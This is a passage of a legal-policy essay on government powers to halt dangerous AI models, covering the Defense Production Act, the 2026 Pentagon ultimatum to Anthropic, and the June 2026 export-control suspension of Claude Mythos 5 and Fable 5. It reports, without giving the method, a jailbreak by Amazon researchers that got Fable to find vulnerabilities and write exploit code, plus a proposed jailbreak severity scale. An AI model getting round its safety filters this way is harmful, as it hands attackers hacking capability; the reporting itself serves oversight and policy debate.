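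His lawyers would therefore argue for the second category. The 1947 debates were about strikes, and the older seizure laws were mostly meant to get goods or services from private businesses. Congress has not voted on whether a President may take over an AI company to stop a model. Bills such as Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act had not become law by December 2026, but an unpassed bill is much weaker evidence of a refusal than the lopsided House vote Frankfurter cited.

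The company would argue for the third category. It could point out that Congress has granted seizure powers many times, always with conditions, and that Jackson himself denied that seizure was an open field. Its argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a law on dangerous models that provided for halt orders but not seizure. A halt order would then fall in the first category, but a President who ignored that procedure and seized the company would be in much the same position as Truman.

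Under current law, the case would probably start in the second category, close to the third. The evidence of danger would then matter a great deal. Clark and the three dissenters believed a President has some power of his own in a grave emergency, and Burton left the question open for an imminent attack. A model already breaking into power stations would resemble such an attack, while one that had done badly in a safety test would be more like the steel strike, a danger officials could foresee and take to Congress.

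The company would also ask for an injunction, and Black's reasoning that the steel companies' losses were hard to measure would help it. A few weeks of lost work, departing researchers and exposed trade secrets would be at least as hard to value as a wage rise in a steel mill. Timing might still favour the government. The steel companies waited about three weeks for their first injunction, and an appeals court stayed it the next day. In that time officials could copy a model's weights or delete every copy they found, and a court could not undo either.

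Truman could return the same mills he had seized. A President who wanted to rely on Vinson's argument, that he was only preserving the situation until Congress could act, would need to keep the weights intact and return them if he lost. He could also have the seizure expire after a short time unless Congress approved it. Frankfurter expressly declined to say whether such a seizure would be lawful.

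## The Defense Production Act, from 1950 to the 2026 threat against Anthropic

To avoid repeating Truman's mistake with an AI company, a President would need a statute, and lawyers would probably look first at the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. The original Act let the government requisition private property, but that power lapsed in 1953, and today's Act does not authorise officials to seize a plant or a data centre. It does let them put government orders ahead of a company's other work and control where scarce goods and services go. In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms.

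### The seven titles

The original Act had seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953 and has repeatedly extended the other three.

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | In force |
| II | Requisition and condemnation of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production | In force |
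| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information-gathering, legal protections and the expiry date | In force |

Title II allowed the President to requisition equipment or supplies only after finding that the need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. Officials then set the compensation. An owner who thought it too low could take 75 per cent at once and sue for the rest, as Cors had done over his tug. In 1951 Congress added a separate provision for condemning land and buildings through the courts, the procedure that Truman's lawyers called too slow for the steel dispute.

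Even Title II would have been an awkward basis for closing a business, because it covered property that the government needed for defence. A President could have used it more easily to take over an AI company's computers for government use than to switch them off.

### What the Act still allows

Title I contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Officials use it mostly through rated orders, which the government pays for and a company must fill before its other work. Suppose a factory makes 100 circuit boards a week and has promised them all to a carmaker. If the Army places a rated order for 60, the carmaker gets only 40 that week. The factory also passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must prioritize the parts it needs.

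The President can also make a company accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Under Commerce Department regulations, however, a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large company, but its executives would take the prison term more seriously. The Act also protects companies that comply from liability, so the carmaker could not recover damages from the factory for its missing boards, even if a court later found the Army's order invalid.

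The allocation power is broader and lets the President decide who gets materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence calls for. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and during the Covid-19 pandemic two administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that officials had barely used the power since Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on the power's limits.

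Congress limited the President's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The President must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market.

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees and purchases to companies that will expand production of something the country needs for defence. Recent Presidents have interpreted that need broadly. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The money came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside in 2025, and the department has also used Title III for power lines and coal-fired plants. But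 paying an AI developer to close a model would be hard to justify under Title III, because it would reduce supply and the title is meant to increase it.

Title VII defines the Act's terms and lets the government demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas. The Biden administration used this power for the Act's first significant application to AI.

### Seizing a plant that refuses an order

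Two statutes outside the Act still let a President seize a plant. One is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, which Justice Clark thought Truman should have considered in 1952. It applies when a company does not fill a compulsory order. The order must be for articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. The President may then seize the plant and run it to produce what the government requires, but the government must pay a fair rent.

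The other statute, in title 10 of the US Code, comes from a 1916 law. It applies only in war or when war is imminent, and only if the owner refuses to accept an order, give it priority or accept a reasonable price. It covers plants that make arms, ammunition and other necessary military supplies, or that could readily convert to making them. It requires the government to pay rent.

A President might try to use section 18 to shut down a dangerous AI model by ordering a military version of it and waiting for the developer to refuse. Officials could then occupy the data centre, run only the version they had ordered and leave the dangerous model off. This would at least give them physical control quickly, and the company would have to ask a court to remove them.

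The plan has several weaknesses. Section 18 covers "articles or materials", whereas Title I of the Defense Production Act also mentions services, and using an AI model over the internet looks more like a service. Many developers rent their machines, so the data centre might belong to a cloud company that had not refused any order. Congress also granted the power to operate a plant for production. If officials left the machines idle, or placed an order only to provoke a refusal, the company could argue that the President had ignored the limits Congress set and so fell into Jackson's third category.

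These statutes are much better suited to a developer that refuses a genuine military order than to one whose model is dangerous. Even where they apply, the government would owe rent for a data centre that it might have been able to close at no cost with a halt order.

### The 2023 reporting requirement

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require information from the developers of the most powerful AI models. They had to report on their training runs, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never finalized them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

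Republicans called the requirement overreach, even though it could not be used to stop a model. It would have helped with a halt, though, because officials trying to find every place where a model might be running would want a list of large clusters and an account of who held the weights. Without the requirement, they would have to ask the company for this information in the middle of a crisis.

Biden's order also set a precedent for applying the Act to AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that the order made it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also stresses that demanding reports under Title VII differs from the compulsion the Pentagon threatened in 2026, apparently under Title I.

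### The ultimatum of February 24, 2026

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with both restrictions.

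Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms. He warned that if it did not, he could use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Rozenshtein analysed the threat the day after the meeting, when nobody outside the talks knew exactly what a formal order would require. He considered two demands the Pentagon might make. It might want the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused the prohibited uses.

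On the first demand, the government could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, since the model's weights and abilities would stay the same. It could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President chose. Anthropic could reply that it sold no one an unrestricted Claude, so the government was demanding a new product. The regulation on regular terms of sale would help the company, but the Commerce Department could override it. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, did not consider either side's case "a slam dunk".

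The dispute over what counts as a new product matters because the Act is not clear on whether the government can make a company supply one. Some federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it can. Baker disagrees and argues that Congress should have granted this power clearly if it intended to. The major questions doctrine, which three justices relied on in the tariff case a few days before the ultimatum, would support his view.

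Anthropic would have had a stronger case against the second demand, because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government could have responded that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had not given courts the power to grant it. The Defense Production Act gives the government some power to compel production, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI did. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech by making it build a model that expressed values the company rejected. Courts have not settled whether training choices are speech.

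Even if the Pentagon had won in court, it might not have received a retrained model. Title I's power to prioritize contracts excludes employment contracts, so an order could bind the company but would not stop its researchers from resigning.

Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic received a formal order, it would comply under protest because of the criminal penalties and seek a restraining order within days. He also thought the threat alone might work. By then, several other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth turned to a different law.

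### The supply-chain designation

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that the department told Anthropic by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

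This reversed the Pentagon's position. A product can hardly be both essential enough to national defence to justify compelling its supply and too risky to keep in military systems. Rozenshtein had noticed the contradiction in February, when Hegseth was already describing Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A partial explanation is that the Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic's control over how the military used Claude, so it might have found an unrestricted version both useful and acceptable. But that makes the designation look more like a response to failed negotiations than a finding about the product's risks.

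The department relied on two designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk that the law covered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain about the rules. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

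The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude, and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. It did not stop Anthropic from developing Claude or selling it to other customers. A separate export-control order in June removed two of the company's models from public use. A government can stop buying a product without taking anything from the seller, but that will not keep a dangerous model out of use if the company has other customers or uses the model itself.

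### Diverting computing power from a model

The Pentagon wanted to use the Act to get more from an AI company. A government that wanted to stop a model might instead use the Act to take away the computers the model depends on. Officials could place rated orders with cloud companies for so much computing that the developer's work had to wait. They could also use the allocation power to direct those companies to reserve their machines for other users.

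The text gives this second method considerable support. Cloud computing is a service, a data centre is a facility, and the President may allocate both on conditions of his choosing. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to reduce or stop production, or to divert facilities from one purpose to another. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could rely on it if a model was attacking power stations or hospitals.

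History also supports a broad interpretation. Congress took the words "upon such conditions" almost unchanged from the wartime law that the War Production Board used to close the gold mines in 1942. The Board thus shut down an industry through a power to allocate materials. Because the Act shields companies that comply, a cloud company could obey an order to cut off one of its largest customers without owing damages for breach of contract.

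The main objection is that allocation means deciding who gets something scarce. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, officials may generally allocate a service only if rated orders cannot meet defence needs, or if relying on them would severely disrupt the economy. A government that emptied a data centre and left it idle would not be allocating its computing power to anyone.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). Officials had barred a Washington fuel-oil dealer from the trade for about a year for selling oil without collecting ration coupons. The Court allowed this under the wartime allocation law because a dealer who ignored rationing was wasting a scarce fuel. But it suggested that it would have viewed the case differently if the officials' reasons had been unrelated to distributing oil efficiently. A developer could argue that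 officials wanted its computing power only because they feared its model. The tariff ruling would also help the developer, because a power to allocate does not obviously include a power to ban.

The government would have a much better case if it needed to use the computing power. Advanced AI chips are often in short supply, and the military has many uses for them. A court would probably accept an order diverting them to a real defence programme, even if officials were also pleased that it slowed the developer down. An order to leave the machines idle would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, although a judge might hesitate to block it while a model was causing serious harm.

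Whether the developer would receive compensation could depend on how it held its computing power. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so the Omnia Commercial Company lost a valuable contract to buy steel plate from it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and Omnia received nothing. Also in 1918, officials diverted a paper mill's water at Niagara Falls to generate more electricity. The mill's owner had a property right to the water, and in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) the Court ruled that the government had to pay for it.

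A developer that bought cloud computing by the hour would be in much the same position as Omnia. One that leased an entire data centre for ten years could make an argument closer to the paper company's. If the developer owned the machines and officials put them to work for the government, it could also rely on *Kimball Laundry*.

Diversion would be better at slowing training than at stopping the use of a finished model. Suppose a developer has 100,000 specialised chips and the government diverts 99 per cent of them. The remaining 1,000 would be far too few to train a comparable model at the same speed, and perhaps too few to serve millions of customers. But if, as Barnett estimates, a finished model can run on a cluster of only a few chips, the company could still run many copies internally. To stop them all, the government would have to control nearly every suitable chip the company could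 reach, including those abroad.

### The Act's status in December 2026

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has recently extended it for short periods. Its main powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and a funding law signed on November 12 revived them about six weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) covers that law, which funded many agencies only until January 30, 2026. By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, Congress had extended the Act again, to September 30, 2026.

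The next stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, in a one-sentence provision printed in the Congressional Record of September 1. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that it became law the day after the House vote. The Act was therefore still in force in early December, days before it was due to expire.

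*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed another funding law by November 30. Lawmakers expected a further stopgap, and the White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31. The Act has its own expiry date, so a law that extended only government funding would not extend it. If Congress did not extend the Act in time, officials would lose the power to issue new rated orders and allocations under Title I. The protection for companies that had complied with earlier orders would continue, as would both plant-possession statutes. A President could still seize a factory that refused a military order under section 18, but could not place an ordinary rated order with it.

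H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the Act for longer, to September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson introduced the bill the day after the ultimatum. It would also renumber the current Title III as Title II, but it would not revive the old requisition power, since none of its four titles covers requisition.

The bill would narrow Title I in some respects. The President would have to consider an order "necessary" for national defence, whereas the current standard is "necessary or appropriate". He could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to deal with a declared emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Those controls could last no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)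 suggests that the emergency condition could restrict all use of Title I. But the bill adds this condition to the subsection on civilian distribution, so a court might decide that it does not apply to ordinary rated orders or to an order directed at one company.

Other changes would strengthen the government's position against an AI developer. The maximum fine under Title I would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Officials could also waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. Those regulations might include the rule that lets companies reject orders for products they do not supply. Anthropic would have wanted to rely on that rule if Hegseth had ordered it to retrain Claude.

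H.R. 7688 would also limit the government's use of the Act to buy shares in companies. The government could not buy shares under the incentive programme that would bring its stake to 15 per cent or more, and only companies unable to raise money privately on reasonable terms would qualify. Officials could not use such an investment to gain control of a leading AI developer.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. Davidson also proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

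## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The government had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against the company, but it did not carry out that threat.

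### From release to withdrawal, June 9 to 12

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that blocked risky requests about hacking and passed them to an older model. American and British government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the US government had approved the release.

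Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the filters. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted US officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

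Officials wanted Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic may have had very little time to decide. The person close to the company said the administration made contact on Friday, June 12, the day of the order.

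Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

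The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would lead to this shutdown and used a rule about foreigners to block the models for Americans too. That is plausible, since officials had already tried to get the company to pause the release altogether.

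### The 18-day suspension

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the two sides then talked almost daily. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei largely stayed out of the talks to reduce friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

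The order also interrupted safety work on the models. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

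He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again on July 1.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

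The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that the two models posed such a risk.

The military-intelligence rule is a poor basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns a defined set of countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule this broadly, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for their concern.

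The department's use of an is-informed letter was less unusual. It has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are confidential and normally name particular customers. They take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation would usually need, which let Lutnick act the same day.

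### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer receives only the answer, not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the department lacked this power.

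For foreigners inside the United States, the government had to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the weights could well fall under the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user does not, because the user sees only the model's answers. In 2016 the department explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

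The government could reply that answers can reveal a great deal. In a technique called distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

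Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool was itself a controlled export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. This would justify blocking such answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Fable's filters could not reliably stop them, a claim Anthropic disputed. Lutnick's letter named only the models and did not rely on particular answers.

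Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called it novel and uncertain. The government's case seems strong as applied to employees who worked directly with the weights but weak as applied to ordinary customers, and only the restriction on customers made Anthropic take the models offline.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether other models on the market had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what it had to do to get the order lifted. One question concerned section 4817, which they said required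 interagency consultation and public notice before the department identified a technology for control.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place, according to S&P Global (2026), but said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. His answer is a better defence of using the military-intelligence rule than of using section 4817, because it does not explain why the process the House members had cited did not apply.

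Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, handled such assessments. Skipping the review allowed the government to issue the order faster, but it also meant no other department had to agree that the evidence justified it.

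### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic objected publicly to the order but did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost access to Fable even if Anthropic had managed to keep it running for Americans.

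Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control law and that no export classification covered a model that customers use over the internet. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that fell behind in a fast-moving field could not catch up. This resembles the steel companies' successful argument in 1952 that money could not make up for their losses.

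The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Montgomery Ward likewise lost its chance of a final ruling when the Army left in 1945. Even the steel companies waited longer for their first injunction than the June order lasted. A government that lifts a halt order quickly may therefore never have to defend it in court.

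### Weights, internal use and compensation

The order ended outside access within hours, but the government did not take any property or secure the models' weights. Lutnick did not order the company to stop training, account for its copies or keep American employees from using the models.

Anthropic almost certainly continued some internal use of the models. During the suspension it investigated the Amazon technique and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it could hardly have measured this without running Fable. CAISI's researchers also tested the old and new safeguards. In its accounts of the suspension, Anthropic does not say whether staff also used the models for ordinary research or programming, but those who were US citizens or permanent residents could lawfully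 have done so.

The order covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees to Mythos until June 26 and to Fable until June 30. Rozenshtein warned early on that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

These gaps mattered little if the danger was outsiders using Fable for hacking, but they would matter far more if officials feared what a model might do inside the company, because an American employee could have kept running it without breaking the order.

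Neither Anthropic nor Legion appears to have sought compensation, and there is no sign the government paid any. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but it sued to have the order lifted. The *Omnia* ruling on frustrated contracts would have weakened a claim for money. Anthropic would have had a weak claim too, since the halt was short and it kept the models. It also had good reasons to avoid a dispute, because investors had recently valued it at more than $900 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it needed the same officials' permission to resume selling its best products.

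### Security measure or political pressure

Supporters of the order could point out that the warning came from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so it was hard to dismiss as an attack by an outsider. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so the same month.

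Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was much smaller. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison, and the government has not publicly offered evidence against it.

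Critics also saw a political motive, given the Pentagon's dispute with the company. In July a federal judge in California seemed to doubt that the supply-chain designation was anything but retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. CEPA, a policy institute, objected that a model the government had reviewed before launch went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

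The jailbreak alone doesn't easily explain why officials chose a nationality rule, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The rule makes more sense if they were worried about China. Semafor had reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a further report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials never raised the issue. A simpler possible explanation is that officials wanted the models offline and used export law, which is about foreigners, because it was the quickest power they had.

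The order looks more like a response to a real worry than a pure pretext, because officials first sought a voluntary pause and lifted the controls after 18 days. Their hostility to Anthropic may still have made them quicker to act, and they have not shown that Fable was more dangerous than models they left on the market.

### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick cited three commitments from Anthropic when he withdrew the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks on its own initiative, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

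Anthropic went further in its own announcement. It promised government testers early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with help from its staff. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set up teams for joint research, to which it would contribute "a significant compute allocation". It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of these commitments expanded on cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier.

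The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under its proposal, a jailbreak would score higher if it:

- gave an attacker abilities well beyond those of existing tools;
- worked for many different kinds of attack;
- took little effort to turn into a real attack;
- was easy to find or already public.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first two criteria. An agreed scale might have given both sides a more useful question to debate in June than whether Fable was a cyber weapon. Part of the burden of the settlement fell on users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests.

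The government paid nothing, and to get its models back on sale, the company offered staff, computing power and early access. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a supposedly voluntary system under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system. The administration had still not published the resulting framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

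That month Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, made the threat more explicit by vowing to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that received such an order could still challenge it, since no court has accepted Lutnick's view of remote access. But it would have to keep the model offline during the case unless it could sort its users by nationality or win a quick injunction.

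## Nexperia and British Steel

In 2025 the British and Dutch governments each intervened in a Chinese-owned manufacturer but left the shares with their owner. British ministers took charge of the steelmaker British Steel in April, and the Dutch minister of economic affairs imposed an order on the chipmaker Nexperia in September. Both governments wanted to keep a business running where it was, unlike the US officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Both gained legal control quickly, but the Dutch then found that most of Nexperia's finished chips came from a plant they could not control, and the British failed for more than a year to agree a price.

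### The Dutch order of September 30, 2025

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips in bulk for cars, phones and other electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, has owned it since 2019. From late 2023 Nexperia held voluntary talks with the Dutch government about economic security. Then the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, received warnings that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. Karremans described the warnings to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He later added that there were plans to close or sharply reduce the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Zhang denies the allegations, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

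Karremans acted under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. No Dutch government had used it before, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Article 2 lets a minister order the holder of certain goods to preserve them, leave them where they are or not use them up, if this is necessary to keep them available "in preparation for emergencies". For example, a minister could stop a merchant from shipping a grain reserve abroad.

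Karremans applied the Goods Availability Act to a whole company. For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff against his wishes. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he could block or reverse any decision that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips. Ordinary production could continue, and Wingtech remained the owner. In a second letter to parliament, in November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs rejected reports that the state had taken control and described its role as supervisory. The order was closer to a halt order than to a requisition, since it restricted changes to the company and left everything else to the managers.

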